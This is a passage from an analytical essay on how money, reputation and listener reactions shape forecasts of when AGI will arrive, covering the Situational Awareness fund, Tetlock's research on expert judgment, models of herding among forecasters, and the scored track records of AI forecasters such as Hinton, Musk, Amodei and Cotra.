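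The fund is probably the clearest case of an early date attracting money. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) describes how its founder turned the essay into an investment thesis, and puts the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reported that it had passed $20 billion by June 2026.

But most of that growth could have come from investment gains rather than new money. The fund had gained more than 1,000% since launch, so less than $2 billion invested at the start would have grown to $20 billion. Investors probably put in more than that, since later deposits had less time to grow, but the fund's reported size mostly reflects how well his shares did.

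The shares then fell, and in July 2026 Aschenbrenner's lenders demanded more collateral. He had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own, and he had to sell most of his publicly traded shares at a discount. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports a 67% loss for the month and $10 billion left. Those figures imply that the fund held about $30 billion at the start of July if nobody withdrew money, but Roytburg puts it at $45 billion before the fall, and Hedgeweek says only "more than $20bn". The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

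Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (19 November 2026) gives the most recent figure for the fund, more than $10 billion. About half of that was an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner is considering raising more money in 2027. A newsletter profile of the fund, also titled *Situational Awareness*, notes that his investors agreed to keep their money in for several years, so they can't leave as soon as they lose faith.

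The essay clearly helped to make his name, but his early backers knew the technology industry and weren't simply responding to a date. They included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. People like these could judge his arguments about chips and data centres, and might have valued his contacts at the AI companies. They could also make money without AGI by 2027 if demand for memory chips grew faster than the market expected, which could happen even if AGI was decades away.

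Aschenbrenner's essay also allowed for AGI arriving later than 2027. He argued that the fast growth in spending would have to slow in the early 2030s, and that if AGI hadn't arrived by then it might take much longer. This implies a distribution much like Kokotajlo's, with a lot of probability this decade and a long tail. The investors could read this in the essay, although most people remember only the 2027 date.

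### Donors who paid for wide ranges

Open Philanthropy paid for one of the best-known wide forecasts, a 2020 draft report by its employee Ajeya Cotra that estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable. She compared the computation it might need with several biological quantities. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was that of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Because these differ by 17 powers of ten, no honest way of combining them could produce a narrow date. She estimated roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and has since moved the median earlier.

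Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose LEAP panel publishes wide ranges and reports disagreement between experts. So at least one large donor has repeatedly funded forecasts that report their uncertainty. But that donor already took AGI seriously, and it might have been less interested in a distribution centred on 2300.

Open Philanthropy has also paid people who argued against early dates. In 2023 it held an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes, and one of the two questions was how likely AGI was by 2043. One of the two top prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that long-term interest rates were too low for financial markets to be pricing in AGI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have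 to offer high rates to attract savings. Open Philanthropy stressed that a prize didn't mean it agreed with the essay.

A year earlier, the FTX Future Fund, the charity where Aschenbrenner had worked, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would move its probabilities far enough in either direction. It collapsed along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange before it could judge the entries. Prizes like these reward forecasters for changing the funder's mind, which favours claims far from the funder's view, whether they predict early or late dates.

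Open Philanthropy wanted Cotra's forecast to guide its own grants, and someone who has to plan with a forecast needs to know its range. Commercial buyers of forecasts may also want a range. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be $128 billion in May 2027, with an 80% interval of $92 billion to $188 billion. An investor in an AI startup, by contrast, is buying a share in the company, and the forecast helps to sell it. Such investors are more likely than buyers of forecasts to reward false precision, if anyone does.

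Donors can also favour early dates for practical reasons, such as believing that their help matters more if little time is left. They would then fund work on early scenarios while thinking a wide range of dates plausible, so their grants, like the investor's cheque, are a poor guide to the dates they expect.

### Research grants

Scientists who apply for ordinary research grants usually promise results within a few years, and reviewers have little use for an AGI date. The closest evidence concerns the language of grant applications. In a 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues analysed thousands of successful and unsuccessful applications to two American government agencies and a Danish foundation. Applications with more promotional words, such as "unique" or "groundbreaking", were more likely to win funding, with up to twice the chance of success.

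Peng and colleagues' result is a correlation, and people with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically. It also concerns how people write, as does Smith and Wooten's count of strong verbs in tweets. The result is a reason to suspect that grant committees reward excitement, but it isn't evidence that they reward exact dates.

### Reasons to keep a forecast private

Money and influence can also keep good forecasts out of public view. The people who best understand how AI might reach human level tend to be either worried about hastening it or hoping to build it first. Those who are worried may refuse to explain a short timeline because the explanation would tell others how to build such a system, and those hoping to build it first don't want to give rivals their plan. Both may state a date without the reasons, and readers then can't tell a well-founded early date from a sales pitch.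 This explanation fits the organisation at the start of Taylor's essay as well as hers does.

Exceptions include people who want to attract support for an approach the leading companies aren't using. Secrecy about the reasons may also matter less than it did a few years ago, because so many people with no stake in any company now discuss AGI in public.

Investors have a similar reason for silence. A fund manager who sees that the market underestimates AI does best to buy before saying so, because saying so raises the price. Aschenbrenner published first. This may have meant paying more for some shares, but he was 22 and had no fund, so he needed investors more than secrecy.

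### The comparison nobody has made

No study has measured whether a startup, charity or research team raises more money when it names a year for AGI than when it gives a range with the same median. Nor has anyone measured the effect of moving the median while keeping the width of the range the same. The cases above differ in the date, the width of the range, the speaker's fame and the state of the business all at once.

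Researchers could test whether early and definite dates attract money by adapting an experiment by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, who sent about 80,000 emails pitching invented startups to 28,000 investors to see whether the founder's apparent sex and race affected the replies. The new emails would pitch AI startups and vary only the forecast. Some investors would read "AGI in 2032", others "AGI in 2032, with an 80% chance of 2028 to 2050", and others either sentence with 2045 in place of 2032. Replying to an email is not the same as investing, but the results would be the first direct evidence on the question.

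## How hedged and bold forecasters have fared

Investors and donors usually pay before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. The risk to their reputation could still discourage forecasters from false precision, if people remembered the year a forecaster named and stopped listening to her once that year passed without the predicted event. The longest track records are for forecasts of politics, economics and the stock market. Those for AI forecasts are shorter, but by late 2026 researchers had scored several large sets of them.

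### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study of expert forecasts in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock was puzzled that respected analysts with excellent credentials disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, and he wondered what it meant to call them experts.

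Over about two decades, Tetlock collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts gave each answer a probability, so Tetlock could check their calibration as well as count how often they were right. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did about as well as someone who gave every answer a probability of one third, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

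Experts' accuracy had more to do with how they thought than with their politics or qualifications. Tetlock used two terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" explain events with one big theory, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and doubt all of them a little. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were less accurate, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own field. The experts the media consulted most were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

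This is better evidence about false precision than a count of strong verbs, because Tetlock measured the probabilities themselves. He also kept the forecasts confidential, so the famous experts had no audience to exaggerate for and apparently believed their narrow forecasts. But the link between fame and overconfidence is only a correlation. Television producers may prefer hedgehogs because one big theory is easy to explain quickly, or years of being treated as an authority may make people overconfident.

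Tetlock also asked experts about their failed forecasts. Many defended them, arguing for example that the event had almost happened or that only the timing was wrong. The timing defence is especially useful to AI forecasters, because nobody can show that a milestone will never arrive.

### Why one famous success proves little

A forecaster can also be bold by predicting something that few others expect. If she is right, she may become famous, but Denrell and Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such success can be a sign of poor judgment.

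Suppose that a boom happens in 10 years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts one only when she has strong evidence, which is rare. A reckless forecaster predicts a boom every other year at random. Their records might look like this:

| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which the forecaster predicts a boom | 4 | 50 |
| Booms correctly predicted | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms | 1 | 45 |
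| Years called correctly, out of 100 | 92 | 50 |

The careful forecaster is far better overall, but the reckless one predicts more of the booms. If the two types are equally common, five of every eight forecasters who predicted a given boom are reckless. A newspaper looking for "the economist who saw it coming" will therefore usually find a reckless one.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economic forecasters. The economists who were best at predicting outcomes far from the average forecast tended to have worse records overall. The economist with the most such successes had the worst overall record in the survey.

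Wild predictions are worthwhile for a forecaster whose audience remembers successes and forgets failures. Someone who makes 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right. But this kind of luck explains only isolated successes. A forecaster who expects fast progress on 20 different measures and is right about most of them probably has some real insight, unless all 20 measures depend on the same cause.

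### When reputation favours the crowd

Economists have also modelled how forecasters behave when they want to appear skilled. In these models, forecasters either copy each other or exaggerate their differences, depending on how their audience judges them.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein assume that some people are skilled and some aren't, and that skilled people tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same evidence. To see what follows, suppose that half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all reach the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and it is right 80% of the time. The others guess independently and are right half the time. Two forecasters answer, and the audience takes both answers as sincere. By Bayes' rule, it should then judge each forecaster like this:

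| The forecaster was | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, like the other forecaster | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, like the other forecaster | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation far more than being wrong alongside another forecaster, because a skilled pair would have made the same mistake together. The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1936, when he wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Suppose that the second forecaster privately disagrees with the first and has no idea which of them is right. If she says so, the audience will on average give her a 33% chance of being skilled, compared with about 56% if she repeats his answer. An audience that suspects copying will be less impressed by agreement, but she still has a reason to stay close to what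 others forecast.

The assumption that forecasters make the same mistakes fits AI forecasters fairly well, since they read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. But the forecasts they want to stay close to have changed. In 2016, a professor who predicted AGI by 2030 would have risked being wrong alone, but by 2026 plenty of people expected the same.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) compares two ways of judging forecasters. In the first, the audience tries to work out how good each forecaster's private evidence was. Suppose everyone expects a milestone in 2040, but one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2030. She gives the two dates equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2035. If she publishes it, her audience will work out that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she thinks 2035 is the best guess, so she would look better informed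 if people believed her evidence had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, she has to publish 2037 or 2038, which is closer to what everyone else expects.

In the second case, a single prize goes to whoever turns out closest. Forecasters then exaggerate how much their views differ from the crowd's, because a prediction near everyone else's rarely wins outright, as in the forecasting contests with a prize for the top few. Fame sometimes works like such a contest, since the public remembers only one or two people who "saw it coming". An academic whose colleagues decide her promotion is closer to the first case, and a blogger hoping for a large audience is closer to the second.

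In all three models, each forecaster gives a single answer, so the models don't show what happens when a forecaster leaves out her range. They explain why dates might cluster or scatter, and they imply that a forecaster's department and her followers could push her in opposite directions.

### What happened to forecasts of AI

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of crowd forecasts on about a million settled questions from four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very consequential areas.

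Early AI forecasts had a mixed record. Six years after the 2016 round of ESPAI, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the survey's 352 experts had got the pace of 32 specific milestones about right. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed a set of forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The review found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of their final forecasts beat a nearly uninformative one, but their average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard.

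The errors since then have mostly been in one direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
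|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But the superforecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and thought machines would capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

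A different crowd did better on AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI's capabilities. Most of these people had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Todd's review, published in October 2026, adds forecasts for 2026, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel:

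| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% task length, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

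FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. METR's figure is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes 80% of the time. All revenue figures are annualised.

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, yet AI passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He did not expect 97% until 2030. The task-length forecasts have not been proved wrong yet, but they probably will be. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to the panel in April and May 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, but METR published one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. If that doubled just once more by the end of the year, it would pass 6 hours.

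AI revenue has grown faster than even people with very early dates for advanced AI expected. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. The 421 forecasters also guessed far too low. Epoch AI considered whether an outdated starting figure in the survey had misled them. It had, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

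In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which almost nobody had expected so soon. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median date for AI solving such a problem or something similar was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who had predicted it. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

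Overall, Todd concluded that company leaders had predicted progress only slightly faster than it turned out to be. Denrell and Fang's argument is a reason to give this result limited weight. Progress was faster than nearly everyone expected, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have looked accurate, whatever her reasons. All these measures also depend heavily on how fast language models improve, so a dozen successful forecasts may be closer to one independent success.

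The 421 forecasters are a better test of skill because some of their errors were overestimates. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 80.9%. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who guessed high on everything would not have been so close on FrontierMath. But the forecasters who predicted early dates for human-level AI were no more accurate than the rest.

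Todd's rule about company leaders, that "six months" means six to 18 months, also works only over short periods. It allows for a wait up to three times as long as the leader said, so a model due in six months could arrive a year late, and AGI predicted "in four years" could arrive eight years late.

### A late centre and a narrow range

A forecast can fail because its median puts progress too late, its range is too narrow, or both. Suppose two people forecast a median FrontierMath score of 30% for September 2026, one with an 80% interval of 20% to 45% and the other with 15% to 96%. Both medians were far below the result of 94%, but the second person's interval included it, so someone who had prepared for that whole range would have been ready.

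Todd's own forecasts show why the two errors need separate tests. Three of his five formal forecasts had outcomes within his intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, he should have expected four of the five to contain the outcome. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence that his ranges were too narrow. The two misses are slightly better evidence that his medians were too late.

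Many cautious forecasts failed on both counts. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years late. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a reader noted that the tournament's report put their 5th percentile at 2025. An 80% interval would have excluded the result, and a 90% interval would only just have included it. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had given this outcome a 16% probability.

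The 2054 forecast is harder to judge, because a median doesn't show how much probability a person gave to the next few years. For a researcher who thought the chance was the same every year, a median wait of 30 years implies a 4% chance within the 21 months it took and a 10% chance within about four and a half years, so her 80% interval would have started in 2029. The LEAP panel answered a similar question much later but wasn't much closer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, about a year before the solution. They gave a 60% chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly.

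A single event happening after forecasters gave it a 4% or 6% chance doesn't prove they were miscalibrated, and neither do several such events that share a cause. But the 2022 tournament, the 2024 survey and the 2025 panel had different participants, and each took place after progress had already surprised many forecasters. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the third miss. A very low probability of AGI this decade is also a narrow claim, even though it sounds modest.

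Todd's explanation of his errors suggests one way that ranges become too narrow. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or whether AI would return to its older, slower trend, so he often settled on a figure halfway between them. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without that kind of reasoning. A forecaster torn between those rates should have expected a two-year gain of either about 28 points or about 12. A compromise of 20, give or take 4, would have excluded both. Giving both figures would have been better, though an interviewer might have found that unsatisfying.

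### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and hospitals are still short of them.

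Most people who repeat Hinton's forecast, one of the most famous narrow forecasts in AI, leave out that he then said it might take ten years. Those ten years would have ended in 2026. In August of that year, an article listed on AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that AI had changed radiologists' work but hadn't replaced them.

The website's verdict is also stricter than Hinton's words warrant. It is based on whether demand for radiologists fell, whereas he predicted that AI would read images better than they do. His advice about training was still bad, because following it would have made the shortage worse. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, a defence that Tetlock's experts also used.

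The failure of Geoffrey Hinton's narrow forecast doesn't seem to have hurt him. His public audience grew enormously in 2023, when he left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. By then he was giving a wide range of 5 to 20 years for AI smarter than people, "without much confidence". He also shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but those prizes rewarded research he had done decades earlier, so they aren't evidence that audiences forgive bad forecasts.

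### Musk and Amodei

In late 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at or near "100%". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted his dates and Dario Amodei's with the LEAP panel's much later ones. After 2025 ended, AI Forecast Ledger recorded Musk's first prediction as a miss.

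Musk never said how to measure whether an AI is smarter than a person. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about eight months after his deadline, so he was arguably not far off for mathematics. For most other things people do, he was too early. In January 2026, he said AI would be smarter than a person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The same month, his AI company, xAI, announced it had raised $20 billion. The investors presumably cared more about its data centres and Musk himself than about whether his 2024 prediction had come true.

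Amodei's forecast was more specific. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The website counts the first part as a miss. But Amodei had given a range of dates and hadn't said whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. A programmer at a bank that still wrote most of its code by hand could reasonably disagree.

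He has also changed milestones over the years, which makes his record hard to judge. Readers commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* discussed two forecasts he made 18 months apart. The first was for an AI that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and the second for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One reader considered them consistent, since the second milestone is much harder. Another agreed that they didn't obviously conflict but thought he had probably been too optimistic in the past. As with Musk, the miss didn't stop investors from buying shares in his company.

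AI Forecast Ledger counts one success among five settled forecasts, but this is not a fair measure of bold forecasters, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and those with early dates are settled first. Its pending forecasts include Hassabis's prediction of AGI in 5 to 10 years and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. If AGI comes much sooner than both men expect, the site can't mark their forecasts wrong until it arrives.

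The one success was an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the site credits to Yudkowsky because he had bet on it against another researcher, Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it only 16%, and Christiano 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the higher probability, but the scorecard counts his hedged forecast as a successful prediction even though he thought the win would probably not happen.

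### Cotra's wide forecast

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the main example of a well-known forecast that spreads its probability over a wide range of dates. She estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Her milestone was demanding, since it required software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

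In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad AI timelines, that these had controlled funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example was the median forecast in Cotra's report, which was 30 years away at the time. He had criticised her method in 2021 and thought that she and the report's sponsors should have listened, though he blamed the sponsors more.

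In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants had been aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Another compared Cotra's forecasts with other people's. In 2020, she predicted that a company would spend $1 billion on training a single model in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters, who had excellent records in other fields, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Altman has said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Cotra did much better than the superforecasters on this question.

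Yudkowsky also said that people do better to admit they don't know than to say things that are wrong. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in 2022 he suggested that a child conceived then had only a fair chance of reaching kindergarten. If AI arrives much later than that, the commenter argued, Cotra deserves credit for resisting very early dates. This seems right, and it points to an unfair incentive to be vague. Critics can blame Cotra for each mistake because she published a long report with every assumption visible, but they have much less to check when a forecaster only gives hints and makes the occasional bet.

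Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report in 2026 and concluded that its forecast was wrong mainly because she had greatly underestimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power that AI needs. He found that most of her other estimates had held up well. A critic suggested that if she had got that input right, she might have adjusted another, because a much earlier date would have looked absurd to respectable people in 2020. Alexander doubted this because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, which left her little freedom to choose another figure. The critic replied that she did have some freedom, since she made about five changes that brought the date forward when she revised her forecast two years later.

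Outsiders cannot settle that argument. But if the critic is right, this is the herding that Scharfstein and Stein modelled, and the pressure was towards a late date. It would also mean that a forecaster can give a very wide distribution and still centre it on a date that colleagues find comfortable.

The two sides would disagree less if they compared probabilities instead of medians. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of perhaps 2034. Cotra gave it 15% by 2036, with a median of 2050. If it arrives by 2036, the first forecaster will have given that outcome four times the probability Cotra did. On the log score, this is the same as the gap between 80% and 20% on a single yes-or-no question. That is a clear win, but a smaller one than the medians suggest. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2036, Cotra will have the better score.

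The milestone Cotra forecast hasn't arrived yet, so it is too early to judge her forecast. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She came third among the 421 forecasters whom Epoch AI scored for 2025. Open Philanthropy kept her on and later put her in charge of its grants for technical AI safety research. Her reputation among critics has suffered more than her career, mostly because she is remembered for the 2050 median, even though she published her whole distribution.

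### What a miss costs

None of these four people has obviously lost an audience, a job or money over a missed date. Hinton is more famous than he was in 2016, Musk and Amodei have raised billions, and Cotra got a more senior job. This doesn't prove that missed forecasts have no consequences for the forecaster.

But four hand-picked cases can't show that. All four people are well known, and those who lost their audience after a bad forecast are much harder to think of because they lost it. Hinton had a lifetime of research behind him, and Musk and Amodei run companies with products to sell. A young researcher with neither might be hurt far more by the same mistake. We also can't know how much more influence the four would have had if they had been right. Perhaps some hospital managers still ignore Hinton's warnings because of what he said about radiologists.

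Cautious forecasters also seem to have suffered little for their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 superforecasters failed to predict most of the progress in AI, but the institute still includes superforecasters in LEAP, and journalists still quote the results. The institute has good reason to include them, because they did as well as experts over all the questions and have since revised their dates. By spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Marcus is still a prominent critic after dismissing a forecast that came true. If neither cautious nor bold forecasters suffer much for being wrong, the lack of a penalty doesn't favour bold forecasters in particular.

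Stock analysts offer better evidence, because they regularly publish forecasts of company profits and researchers can follow their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the average, even when those forecasts were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts accordingly made forecasts closer to the average. This supports the view that a famous professor risks less than his student does by publishing an unusual date for advanced AI.

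Hong and Kubik (2003) looked at which analysts moved to more prestigious firms. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up, but so were those who were more optimistic than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts whose firm had helped sell the shares they wrote about. An employee who forecasts AGI while her company is raising money is in a similar position. However, an early date isn't always good news, and the analysts in these studies were rewarded for high forecasts rather than narrow ones.

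## Arguments for and against naming a year

Missed dates don't seem to have cost famous forecasters much, but they might cost other people who share the forecaster's views. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, makes this worry part of a case against single years. Ord studies AI governance at Oxford, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Well-informed people still disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, so nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years.
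2. Many of these people hold wide distributions themselves.
3. Most listeners take a named year to mean that the event will almost certainly happen at about that time.
4. When the year passes quietly, the public writes off whoever named it, and perhaps everyone with similar views.

He concludes that people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away (2029 to 2126).

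Ord also broke down Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term. Someone who planned only for the most likely term, the next one, would ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 65%.

A forecaster could accept either half of Ord's argument without the other, because disagreement among experts is relevant to what she should believe, while listeners' reactions affect only what she should say.

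### Whether disagreement calls for a wide range

Ord argues that forecasters who give a narrow range assign almost no chance to equally well-informed opponents seeing things more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". This argument holds only if the opponents are in fact equally well informed.

Ord seems right that disagreement among AI forecasters should make people less sure, because these forecasters mostly share the same evidence and disagree about what it implies. If they had independent evidence, the average of their forecasts would be more reliable than any single forecast, just as the average of slightly different readings from two kitchen scales is more reliable than either reading. Disagreement of that kind wouldn't call for more uncertainty.

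The width of a listener's forecast depends partly on how much she trusts each forecaster. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032, and another is certain that it will arrive between 2045 and 2070. A listener who trusts them equally needs a central 80% interval that reaches well into both periods. To leave out the later period, she would have to give the first forecaster at least 90% of her trust.

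A track record could in principle justify relying on one group of forecasters and ignoring another. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster earns trust in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If those results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1, which leaves the superforecasters with a quarter of the trust, too much to ignore.

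Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would mostly reflect skill at predicting test scores, and forecasters who did well on such questions in 2025 disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, which gives some support to early dates, but nobody's record yet justifies trusting them nine times as much as everyone else about AGI.

Ord's claim that many experts hold wide distributions is true of those who publish them. He compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot. However, people who publish whole distributions are probably the most inclined to be unsure. Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" left a range of about five years, and many ESPAI respondents were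 nearly certain that all occupations would, or would not, be automated by 2100.

Ord's claim is much stronger for AGI and whatever follows it than for an automated coder. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder was only a little over three years wide.

### Whether late 2026 justified narrower forecasts

Ord published his essay in March 2026, eight months before METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Several people then changed their forecast dates. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

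These forecasts gave earlier dates, but not necessarily narrow ranges. In November, Lifland and colleagues still put the chance of AGI arriving after 2027 at about 50%. Ord's milestone also comes after the step from automated AI research to everything else, and METR's report, as Tadepalli argued, has no evidence about that step. The evidence therefore justified a narrower range for an automated AI researcher, but did much less to narrow the range for transformative AI.

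New evidence makes people more certain on average, but a particular surprise can make them less certain. Someone who is 95% sure her keys are in the kitchen has many more places to search once she learns they aren't there. The speed-up was a large surprise of this kind given the AI Futures Project's model, so the model's users had good reason to trust it less afterwards.

None of this proves Ord's distribution right. He gave only a 10% chance of arrival within three years. If the takeover Christiano fears happens in 2027, Ord's distribution will have given that outcome little probability despite being extremely wide.

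### What listeners do with a year

Ord suspects that academics hope people will hear a named year as a median, but that most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Some evidence supports him. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the *AI 2027* website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been the year it considered most likely. The note would probably have been unnecessary if readers had already understood this.

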